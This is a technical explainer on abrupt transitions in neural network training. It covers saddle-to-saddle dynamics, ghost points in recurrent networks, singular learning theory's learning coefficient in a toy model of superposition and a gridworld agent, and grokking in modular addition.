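In other networks, the random starting weights determine which unit grows first. This happens when a unit's response is quadratic in its incoming weights, as in a simplified form of attention without the softmax function. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is $dv/dt = v^2$, whose solution is $v(t) = 1/(1/v_0 - t)$. Suppose one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008. At $t = 99$, the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.038. Under exponential growth, the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. A small initial lead is therefore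 enough for one unit to grow large while the others stay close to zero.

When the data determine the pace of learning, each new direction is spread across many units. When the initial weights determine it, the network adds units one at a time, and each new component sits in a single unit, which probably makes the component easier to find and ablate.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, linear networks and the simplified attention model also responded differently to changes in the setup. Making a linear network wider had little effect on its loss curve. Adding heads to the attention model shortened the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. When all the patterns were equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the attention model's plateaus only got shorter.

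Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on real data by training two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart. The initial weights had a standard deviation of one millionth. Some of the networks were linear, and others used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The loss fell in two abrupt drops, and at each drop one singular value of the first layer's weight matrix grew. A third singular value stayed near zero throughout. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are hard to distinguish. In the linear network, the singular value that sets the plateau's length is 1.38 for 3 and 5, compared with 3.90 for 0 and 1. The singular values match the plateau lengths only approximately, but the theory predicts the main pattern correctly even though the data had not been whitened.

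### What is proved and what is heuristic

The theorems on embedded fixed points and invariant manifolds hold for networks of any depth built from layers of this form. The results on growth rates apply only to two-layer networks near the start of training, and Zhang and colleagues derive them by dropping the smaller terms from the equations. Their claim that training then follows the manifold closely enough to reach the next saddle, and does so repeatedly, is heuristic. They don't know how close to a manifold the weights must be for this to work.

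Researchers have proved the whole sequence of saddles for diagonal linear networks, where each input coordinate has its own separate chain of weights, in the limit of very small starting weights. For fully connected linear networks, the whole sequence also follows if the inputs are white and the starting weights are small and aligned. Without those assumptions, theory covers the approach to the first saddle after the one at zero, but not the later ones.

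Kumar and Haupt (2025) made some progress on later saddles in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*. They studied networks whose output scales with a power of the weights, near saddles where some neurons have zero weights. They proved that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights remain small but settle into a definite direction. They observed in experiments, but could not prove, that the network then moves on to another saddle of the same kind.

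It is also unclear whether Zhang and colleagues have found all the manifolds. If the list of fixed points were complete, researchers could infer from a plateau that fewer units could compute the network's current solution. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) partly answers this by proving that in generic two-layer networks, every invariant manifold that the architecture imposes comes from a symmetry of the architecture. A particular data set might still create others.

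### When the plateaus disappear

Large random starting weights remove the plateaus. In the two-weight equations, the strength $bc$ changes at the rate $(b^2 + c^2)(s - bc)$. If $b$ starts at 10 and $c$ at 0, the network's output is zero at first, but $b^2 + c^2$ stays near 100 for moderate $s$. The strength therefore approaches $s$ exponentially from the start, as in a single-layer network. A small initial output doesn't produce a plateau unless the weights are also small.

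Kumar and Haupt describe the same contrast for networks in general. Large starting weights put training in the "lazy regime", where the weights stay close to their starting values and the dynamics are nearly linear. Small starting weights change a lot during training and adapt to features in the data. Zhang and colleagues found that between these extremes, plateaus gradually get shorter as the starting weights get larger, but the network still learns simpler solutions first.

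Plateaus also depend on where the weights start, not only on how large they are. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large weights close to an invariant manifold. If the manifold had fewer effective units than the task required, the loss fell exponentially at first and then went through plateaus. If it had exactly the right number, the loss fell quickly with no plateau, even though the network learned the same kind of low-rank solution as one that starts from small weights. A loss curve without plateaus is therefore weak evidence that a network is in the lazy regime.

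Some architectures have few plateaus or don't fit the theory. A linear network with a single output needs only one unit, so it has only the initial plateau near zero. Tanh units, whose response is almost linear for small inputs and flattens out for large ones, also line up along one direction early in training. But their alignment doesn't define an invariant manifold, and the theory doesn't predict what happens after the first drop. Full transformers also show plateaus, but no proof covers their combination of attention, ordinary layers and connections that skip layers.

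### Ghost points in recurrent networks

A loss curve can also stall and drop with no saddle point in weight space. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, show this for recurrent networks, which process a sequence over time by feeding their internal state back into themselves. In their simplest model, the output should stay at 0 until time $T$ and then switch to 1. The state $\kappa$ starts at zero and changes according to

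$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = r + \kappa^2$$

Here $t$ is time within one run of the task, and training adjusts only $r$. When $r$ is positive, the state diverges to infinity at time $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$, and the output switches on at that moment.

If $r$ is negative, the state has two resting points and settles at one of them. These points merge when $r$ reaches zero and vanish when it becomes positive. Such a change in the number or kind of resting points is called a bifurcation. When $r$ is slightly above zero, the state still spends a long time near where the two points met, and this slow region is called the ghost. The network can use the ghost as a timer, and the right setting is $r^* = \pi^2/(4T^2)$.

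Dinc and colleagues trained the model with $T = 100$, starting with $r$ at ten times the right value, $r^*$. The loss measures how much too early the output switches on, and its gradient is $\pi/(4r^{3/2})$. The gradient is about 32 times smaller at the start than near $r^*$, because a change in $r$ hardly affects the timing when the state already escapes quickly. The loss stayed high and then fell abruptly around step 1,500. Solving the equation for $r$ shows that the loss takes about 1,500 steps to halve and only about 35 more to get close to zero. No bifurcation occurs, since $r$ stays positive throughout. The change is much more abrupt than those of the two-layer linear network in the table.

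The model also explains why some plateaus never end. If $r$ drops below a quarter of $r^*$, the output doesn't switch on before the trial ends. Small changes in $r$ then have no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. A large enough learning rate will push $r$ below this threshold, and doubling the delay $T$ makes the highest safe learning rate 32 times smaller. Dinc and colleagues saw something similar when they trained 100 recurrent networks at a high learning rate. Of these, 48 got stuck, and those networks started learning again when the researchers made their outputs less confident.

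The simplest of these networks, in which a single variable describes the activity of 100 neurons, also had no bifurcation. It had exactly one resting point after every pass through the data, and a ghost formed as the loss dropped. In a slightly richer network that had to remember which of two cues it had seen, the loss dropped twice. The first drop involved a bifurcation, which created a separate resting point for each answer. The second came with two ghosts that delayed the answer until it was due. Abrupt learning can therefore happen with or without a bifurcation.

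### What was growing during the plateau

A deep linear network gains a new component at each drop in the loss. The component is almost absent from the network's output before the drop and at nearly full strength afterward. Squared error is a continuous metric, so a scoring threshold can't be the cause. In this sense, the drop marks a real change in what the network computes.

But the new component grows exponentially throughout the plateau, before the jump, so $\log a$ is a progress measure that rises almost linearly while the loss hardly changes. For the weak pattern in the table, the strength rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, in the first 1.16 units of time, while the pattern's share of the loss falls by less than 2%. From those two measurements of strength, one could extrapolate the line and predict the jump at 3.45. Unlike most progress measures, this one can be used in advance, because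 the patterns can be found from the data before training begins.

Ablation at a single checkpoint would not reveal any of this. Setting the weak pattern's weights to zero when its strength is 0.01 raises the loss only from 0.49 to 0.50, so the component looks irrelevant. Under exact gradient flow, however, the network would then stay at the saddle and the jump would never come, though any noise in training would restart the growth. Resetting the strength to 0.001 instead would delay the jump by 1.16 units of time.

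The one-parameter ghost model has no dormant component to remove, because its only parameter affects the output from the start. The loss drops when training brings this parameter close to the right value, and the mechanism is the same before and after the drop.

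## Toy models of superposition and the phase transitions of singular learning theory

For a deep linear network, theorists can list the solutions near which training stalls, and can often say which one comes next. Singular learning theory (SLT), developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, compares solutions in a much wider class of models. It describes each region of weight space by its lowest loss and by a coefficient for how much the weights can vary before the loss gets noticeably worse. From these, researchers can calculate how much data it takes for a more accurate solution whose weights can vary less to become the more probable one. They call this switch a Bayesian phase transition. It happens as the data set grows, not as training goes on, so connecting it to jumps during training takes a further argument.

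### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The second condition means that every small change to the parameters has a first-order effect on the predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), that being singular is a property of a whole class of models.

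Neural networks fail both conditions. In a linear network with two weights $b$ and $c$, only the product $bc$ matters, so weights of 2 and 3 give the same function as 1 and 6. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. This freedom to change the weights without changing the function exists almost everywhere in weight space, but other freedoms exist only in particular places. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. A network that leaves some units unused therefore has more freedom than one that uses them all, and the learning coefficient measures this difference.

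### The learning coefficient

Take a local minimum $w^*$ and all the nearby weights whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than a small tolerance $\epsilon$. Watanabe proved that the volume of this set shrinks according to

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues call it the local learning coefficient (LLC) when it describes the neighborhood of a single solution. The whole number $m$ adds a logarithmic correction, which disappears when $m = 1$.

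With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$. This interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If the tolerance $\epsilon$ falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$, the first interval shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002, but the second shrinks only from 0.2 to 0.02. The solution with the lower $\lambda$ is more degenerate, meaning that more of the nearby weights are almost as good.

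If a model has $d$ weights and each adds its own square to the loss, each contributes 1/2 to the LLC, for a total of $d/2$. Every regular model with $d$ weights has this value. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing, so in simple cases you can find the LLC by counting the independent directions in which the loss rises and dividing by two. This method fails where the loss is flatter than quadratic or where several sets of good weights cross. For a loss of $w_1^2w_2^4$, the LLC at the origin is 1/4.

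The LLC differs from ordinary measures of flatness, which depend on curvature. Rescaling a weight by a factor of 10 changes the curvature a hundredfold and the constant $c$ tenfold, but does not change the exponent, which is the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

### When the more accurate solution takes over

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$ over the weights, then reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data. After $n$ examples, the weighting factor is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to

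$$Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where the integral runs over the region. Its free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

The best weights in the region, with loss $L$, contribute a factor of $e^{-nL}$. Other weights contribute much only if their loss is within about $1/n$ of the best, and those weights fill a volume proportional to $(1/n)^{\lambda}$. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives

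$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The first term grows faster than the second. With little data, a region with a low coefficient can win despite a higher loss, but with enough data the loss decides. Suppose one solution has loss 0.10 and coefficient 5, and another has loss 0.05 and coefficient 20:

| Examples, $n$ | Free energy, loss 0.10 and $\lambda = 5$ | Free energy, loss 0.05 and $\lambda = 20$ |
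|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 188.2 |
| 2,225 | 261.0 | 265.4 |
| 2,425 | 281.5 | 277.1 |
| 5,000 | 542.6 | 420.3 |

The two are equal where $0.05\,n = 15\log n$, which is near $n = 2{,}300$. Probability depends exponentially on free energy, so the relative probability of the two solutions changes quickly around this point, although the solutions themselves stay the same. At 2,225 examples the odds are nearly 80 to 1 in favor of the first solution, and at 2,425 they are nearly 80 to 1 against it.

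The formula holds for large $n$ and leaves out terms that stay constant or grow very slowly. These terms can move the crossing point, and in small examples they move it a lot.

### Estimating the LLC

No one can compute the volume directly for a network with many weights. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises when the weights wander around the solution. They sample weights with probability proportional to

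$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

The second term in the exponent keeps the samples near $w^*$. The estimate is the mean rise in loss times a known factor:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{mean of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

The one-weight examples show why this works. If the pull toward $w^*$ is weak enough to ignore, a loss of $w^2$ has a mean of $1/(2n\beta)$ over the samples, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. For $w^4$, the mean is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4. With 1,000 training examples, $n\beta$ is about 145, so a mean rise in loss of 0.05 would give an estimate of about 7.2.

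Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, adds a pull back toward $w^*$, and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so the method works for large networks, though the result depends on the step size and other settings. If $w^*$ is not a minimum, the samples may have lower losses than $L_n(w^*)$, which can make the estimate negative.

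Lau and colleagues also estimated the LLC of an image classifier during training. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even when the training loss was nearly zero in every run, so the LLC can distinguish between networks with almost the same training loss.

### Six inputs in two dimensions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced toy models of superposition to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, chose a version small enough for exact calculation. It compresses six inputs to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

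$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

In each training example, one input has a random value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. The matrix $W$ has six columns of two numbers, so it assigns each input an arrow in the plane. Output $i$ responds to input $j$ in proportion to the dot product of their arrows. Arrows at right angles don't interfere, and ReLU removes the negative response between arrows more than a right angle apart. Arrows less than a right angle apart cause false responses, which a negative bias can partly suppress.

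With four arrows at right angles, each of length 1, the network reproduces four inputs perfectly and does not represent the other two. It cannot represent a fifth input without some interference. Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. The arrows have length 1.17 and the biases are $-0.28$ in the 5-gon, compared with 1.32 and $-0.62$ in the 6-gon.

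There are also variants in which the network outputs a constant for an input it doesn't represent. The best constant is 1/12, the average value of each input. A plus sign marks a polygon with one such constant:

| Solution | Treatment of the six inputs | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺ | four represented, one constant guess, one ignored | 0.104 | about 5 (estimated) |
| 5 | five represented, one ignored | 0.069 | 7 |
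| 5⁺ | five represented, one constant guess | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| 6 | all six represented | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The exact LLCs can be found by counting the directions in weight space that change the function. The network has 18 weights, twelve in $W$ and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the function, so 17 directions matter for the 6-gon, and the LLC is half that, 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth bias can take any negative value and the sixth arrow can move freely as long as it stays short. Three more directions therefore don't matter, which lowers the LLC to 7.

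The 4-gons are harder to treat because the loss is not analytic there, meaning that no single power series describes it around those points. SLT normally assumes an analytic loss, so Chen and colleagues relied on sampled estimates for the 4-gons, which play a part in most of the transitions they saw in training.

### One transition in the posterior, others in training

The free energy formula predicts a transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at $n = 601$. Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling the posterior with a standard Monte Carlo method, using ten data sets for each value of $n$. They classified each sample by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

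This is good evidence that the formula can work at modest sample sizes, but the close match depends on one of its less certain terms. Chen and colleagues included a constant for the prior, which makes the longer arrows of the 6-gon less probable. Without that constant, the same calculation would give about 445. They acknowledge that theorists don't understand the constant terms well and that they themselves assumed the prior contributes most. Their classification of the samples also becomes unreliable below about 400 examples.

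They then trained the network on 1,000 examples by gradient descent on small batches (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), starting close to a 4-gon so that the runs would pass through solutions with a high loss. In fewer than a third of the 30 seeds, the network moved from one critical point to another. When it did, the loss plateaued, dropped quickly and leveled off again, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". In one run, the network went from a more degenerate 4-gon to 4⁺ and then to 5.

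In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from posterior samples at $n = 100$. The losses again settled at the values of known critical points, and the solutions with lower loss had higher LLCs. The LLC estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative at the standard settings. They say the ordering is still correct, but the values mean little for these solutions.

The same polygons thus appear in the posterior and in training. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that every transition between two solutions in training has a matching transition in the posterior. A drop in loss with a clear fall in the LLC would normally contradict this hypothesis. A solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC has lower free energy at every sample size (unless the constant terms reverse the order), so the posterior never switches from one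 solution to the other.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than the matching polygons suggest. The transition from a 5-gon to a 6-gon was confirmed in the posterior but never occurred in training. For the transitions that did occur in training, the evidence comes mostly from calculated free energy curves. These curves suggest a Bayesian counterpart in most cases, but for two transitions between very degenerate 4-gons, the counterpart would occur at such small sample sizes that the analysis is inconclusive.

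### More data or more steps

The training runs used a fixed data set of 1,000 examples. At that size, the 6-gon is more than a thousand times as probable as the 5-gon according to the free energy formula, yet training stalled at 4-gons and 5-gons. A plateau therefore doesn't mean that the network has reached the most probable region for the data it has.

One reply is that when a network is trained on each example only once, as many language models nearly are, every step uses new data, so $n$ grows with training time. This makes the analogy more natural, but an SGD step still isn't a Bayesian update on the new examples. It changes the weights only slightly, so it can't jump to a distant region that has become more probable.

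Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains the plateaus more directly, without using the posterior. The free energy adds the prediction that the network will usually move to solutions with a higher LLC as the loss falls, but it doesn't predict how many steps the network will spend on a plateau.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

SLT researchers often describe the LLC as a measure of complexity. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse disputes what this implies and argues that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalize to examples outside the training data. The coefficient depends on how the weights produce the function, so a complicated function can have a low coefficient in one model and a high one in another.

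Skalse's example is a polynomial model with 15 parameters, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model computes $a^3x^2 + bx^4$. If the data come from $x^2$, the right setting is $a = 1$, $b = 0$, and the loss rises quadratically in both directions, so $\lambda = 1$. If the data come from $x^4$, the right setting is $a = 0$, $b = 1$, and the loss rises only as $a^6$ in the $a$ direction, so $\lambda = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3$. The quartic has the lower $\lambda$ only because the model's $x^2$ term is written with $a^3$ instead of $a$.

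Murfet replied that the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a given model, which need not match the complexity of the function itself. Murfet thinks that SLT comes close to explaining how models with more weights than data points can generalize at all, but that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks do so on real data. Other defenders called the polynomial example contrived and expected low coefficients to go with simple functions in practice. Skalse agreed that the two are probably correlated in neural networks, but pointed out that this is an extra assumption, not a result of the theory.

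Skalse is right about generalization, but the objection matters less for the study of phase transitions, where Skalse also expects SLT to be useful. The free energy formula compares solutions within one model, and the comparison is valid whether or not the favored function is simple in any wider sense. The objection does affect how to describe the staircases. A rise in the LLC means that fewer nearby weights do almost as well. In the toy model, the LLC rises as the model represents more inputs, but we can see this from the arrows and couldn't infer it from the coefficient alone.

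### How close SGD comes to Bayesian sampling

A posterior covers all of weight space, while a training run follows one path. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, partly connect the two for the late stage of training. They found that the weights of trained networks usually drift more slowly than in ordinary diffusion, where the distance grows with the square root of time. They model this as diffusion through a porous material, with the LLC describing the shape of the pores. Where the LLC is roughly constant, the weights should settle into a distribution of the form

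$$p(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/D}$$

where $D$ depends on the LLC and on how freely SGD moves (with one scaling constant set to 1). The Bayesian likelihood of $m$ examples is $e^{-mL(w)}$, which is the same expression raised to the power $mD$. SGD would then rank the weights in a region by loss just as the likelihood does, but concentrate on the best ones more or less strongly.

To test this, they trained many identical small networks on a two-dimensional classification task, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared them with SGLD samples from the posterior. One cluster was more common among the SGD solutions than among the posterior samples. After the correction, the two distributions were almost the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.009. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the correction contains a length scale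 that they chose by comparing the theory with the SGD results.

The result also applies least to phase transitions, which matter most for explaining sudden changes. It assumes that the LLC is roughly constant, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker expect away from phase transitions, so it describes how SGD behaves within a phase, not how it gets from one to another. It doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which can behave differently at different times in training. In the abstract of the final version (ICLR 2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to plain SGD and add that a steady state may not exist.

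Two mathematical papers replace SGD with gradient flow plus noise that is equally strong in all directions. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how weights move among settings that all have zero loss. For a loss of $w_1^2w_2^4$, these settings are the two coordinate axes. Away from the origin, the LLC is 1/2 on the axis $w_1 = 0$ and 1/4 on the axis $w_2 = 0$. Weights that start on the first axis drift toward the origin, then get trapped on the second. In general, the noise pulls the weights toward regions with a lower LLC, and the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. Larsson derives the limiting motion but doesn't prove that the noisy process converges to it.

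Once the loss can't fall any further, noise should lower the LLC, which is the opposite of a staircase step, where the loss drops and the LLC usually rises. Larsson also treats the connection to Watanabe's theory as an open problem, because SLT describes the true loss as the sample grows, while training minimizes the loss on a fixed sample.

### How long a transition takes

The free energy formula contains no clock. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, derive one for a special case: two separate sets of zero-loss weights with a single ordinary saddle point between them. At a low noise level $\varepsilon$, the mean time to cross from the first set to the second is approximately

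$$C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda - d/2}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}\,e^{h/\varepsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $h$ is the height of the barrier, and $\lambda$ and $m$ describe the set where the weights start. The barrier height matters most because it appears in the exponential. If the barriers are equal, a lower coefficient means a longer stay. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, lowering the coefficient by 1 makes the stay about 100 times longer, apart from changes in the constant $C$.

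Wang and Zhu's formula helps explain how the posterior can switch while training doesn't. Training may not reach even a much more probable region if a high barrier lies in between. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason to expect that some Bayesian transitions have no counterpart in training. But the formula doesn't apply directly to the staircases, where the loss falls from one solution to the next, or to SGD, whose noise varies with the weights.

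In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a simpler idea from chemistry, that the time to a transition depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 first memorized the training examples and later solved new ones. Across these 168 runs, the relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In 60 toy models of superposition, the direction depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions, and the result was inconclusive.

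The weak results are not surprising. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the barrier between the starting and ending states, not on the difference between them, and the same is true of Wang and Zhu's formula. Lakkapragada names estimating such barriers as the next step.

### An agent that looks for cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. They proved that the free energy formula still holds under certain conditions. Environments without randomness satisfy these conditions if the network can represent an optimal policy.

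The test environment is an 11 by 11 grid in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The network usually went through three phases. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. Then it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. In the last phase, it went straight to the cheese. The mean LLC over 25 runs was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose quickly as the regret dropped.

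A threshold in the score can't explain these drops. Elliott and colleagues computed the regret exactly from the probabilities of all actions in all 14,520 possible states, so it is a continuous metric. However, they chose the main setting because it produced two transitions most often. In some other settings, the network went directly from the first phase to the third.

The second phase also shows why stopping training on a plateau can be a bad idea. An agent stopped there has learned to seek the corner, although its designer probably wanted it to seek the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a degenerate solution with higher regret can similarly hide a better one in other reinforcement learning systems. They describe the exact relation between their posterior and SGD as an open problem, so the experiment supports the predicted pattern more strongly than the proposed cause.

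### Equal steps for different changes

In the toy model, the arrows show what happened at a step in the LLC. When training goes from 4⁺ to 5, the network begins to respond to a fifth input, and the other arrows move to make room. This is a change of mechanism, and the LLC rises by about 2.

The height of a step in the LLC doesn't show what kind of change took place, though. From 5 to 5⁺, the LLC rises by 1.5 because the network starts to output a constant for the sixth input, while the other five arrows stay as they were. From 5 to 6, it also rises by 1.5, but here the network represents the sixth input and rearranges the other five arrows. A move from 5⁺ to 6 would replace the constant with a real representation but leave the LLC at 8.5, so the LLC alone wouldn't show that transition.

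These experiments also show no sign that the LLC gives advance warning. Chen and colleagues report that it jumps when the loss drops, but they measured it every 30 epochs (passes through the data) and smoothed it over six measurements, so a lead much shorter than 180 epochs would be hard to see. In a deep linear network, by contrast, the strength of a pattern grows measurably throughout the plateau.

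The gridworld agents raise the opposite problem, because their LLC gradually fell late in the third phase while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy. But they didn't trace or ablate any components, and a drift like the one Larsson describes could lower the LLC without a new circuit replacing an old one.

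## Modular addition and delayed generalization

Nobody traced what was happening inside the cheese-seeking agents while the LLC drifted and the policy hardly changed, but researchers have traced such a hidden change in detail for modular addition. In modular addition, as with hours on a clock, the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number $P$, so with $P = 113$, 100 plus 50 is 37. A small network trained on some of the possible pairs soon gets those pairs right by memorizing them but fails on the rest. Thousands of steps later, with training accuracy still at 100%, it suddenly gets the unseen pairs right too. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and called it grokking.

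In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for $P = 113$ and tested it on the rest. Every update used the whole training set, so one epoch was one step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy took around 10,000 epochs to do so.

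### Addition by rotation

The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The first layer supplies the sine and cosine of this angle for each input. The attention heads and neurons then multiply these values to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs, the cosine is

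$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

The last layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score (a logit), which is approximately a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

over several frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle to pick out the right answer, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

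This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and ablations support it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers the same probability gives a loss of 4.73, so without these directions the finished network does worse than a uniform guess.

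### Progress behind a flat test score

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints using two progress measures based on the ablations. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the scores, so it measures how well the network would do with the trigonometric circuit alone. The excluded loss, computed on the training pairs, removes those frequencies and keeps the rest. It rises when the network starts to depend on the circuit for examples it had previously memorized.

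| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | near zero | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the middle phase, the network gradually replaces memorized answers with computed ones, even on the training pairs, but this change doesn't show in the training loss or the test loss. The new circuit is already in place by the time test accuracy jumps, and the jump coincides with the removal of the memorizing circuit.

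A simple model shows why the new circuit can have little effect on test accuracy for so long. Suppose the circuit adds an amount $g$ to the score of the right answer, while the memorizing components add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to all 113 scores on pairs outside the training set. The right answer's score must exceed the largest of the 112 other scores, which is typically around $2.5\sigma$. With $g = \sigma$, the network gets about 8% of these pairs right, and with $g = 4\sigma$ about 90%. Test accuracy can therefore rise quickly when the noise goes away, even if $g$ hardly changes. The network also starts getting these pairs right at about the same time, because they all depend on the same circuit.

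Scoring answers as right or wrong makes the jump sharper but doesn't cause it, since the test loss, which is a continuous metric, also drops suddenly. Some changes inside the network aren't gradual either. The slope of the restricted loss changes when grokking begins, and the weights concentrate on a few frequencies much faster during cleanup than before.

Calculating the restricted and excluded losses requires the finished network's frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the jump will come. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks a more general measure, how closely a network's internal activity matches Fourier waves, in five runs with $P = 97$. The match also rose early, from 0.115 to about 0.25 in the first 200 steps, while the network was still memorizing. It kept rising until the test score jumped, on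 average at step 14,260.

### What weight decay contributes

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero at each step. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, it multiplies each weight by 0.999 per epoch, so a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 700 epochs. Circuit formation lasted 8,000 epochs, long enough for decay to erase the memorizing weights, so the gradient must have kept restoring them for as long as the training loss depended on them. When the new circuit could fit the training pairs without them, the gradient restored them less and decay removed them.

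Weight decay also favors the new circuit because the circuit reaches the same low loss with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other regularization, these networks didn't grok, and with less of it they took much longer. With enough training pairs, training and test loss fell sharply at the same time, with no gap between them, so the delay isn't a necessary part of learning the circuit.

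The amount of data matters because each additional pair makes memorization less efficient, while the trigonometric circuit stays about as efficient as before. Varma and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 and derived two predictions. A network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if training continues on a much smaller data set ("ungrokking"). Near the critical amount of data, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network should end up generalizing only partly ("semi-grokking"). Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed both predictions. This supports the theory more strongly than a good fit to existing curves would, because the theory predicted effects that nobody had been looking for.

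### Does the change sharpen as the system grows?

Physicists call a steep change a phase transition only if there is an order parameter, a quantity that takes clearly different values in the two phases, as magnetization does in a magnet above and below its critical temperature. The order parameter still changes smoothly in a finite system, so the evidence for a transition is that the change gets sharper as the system grows.

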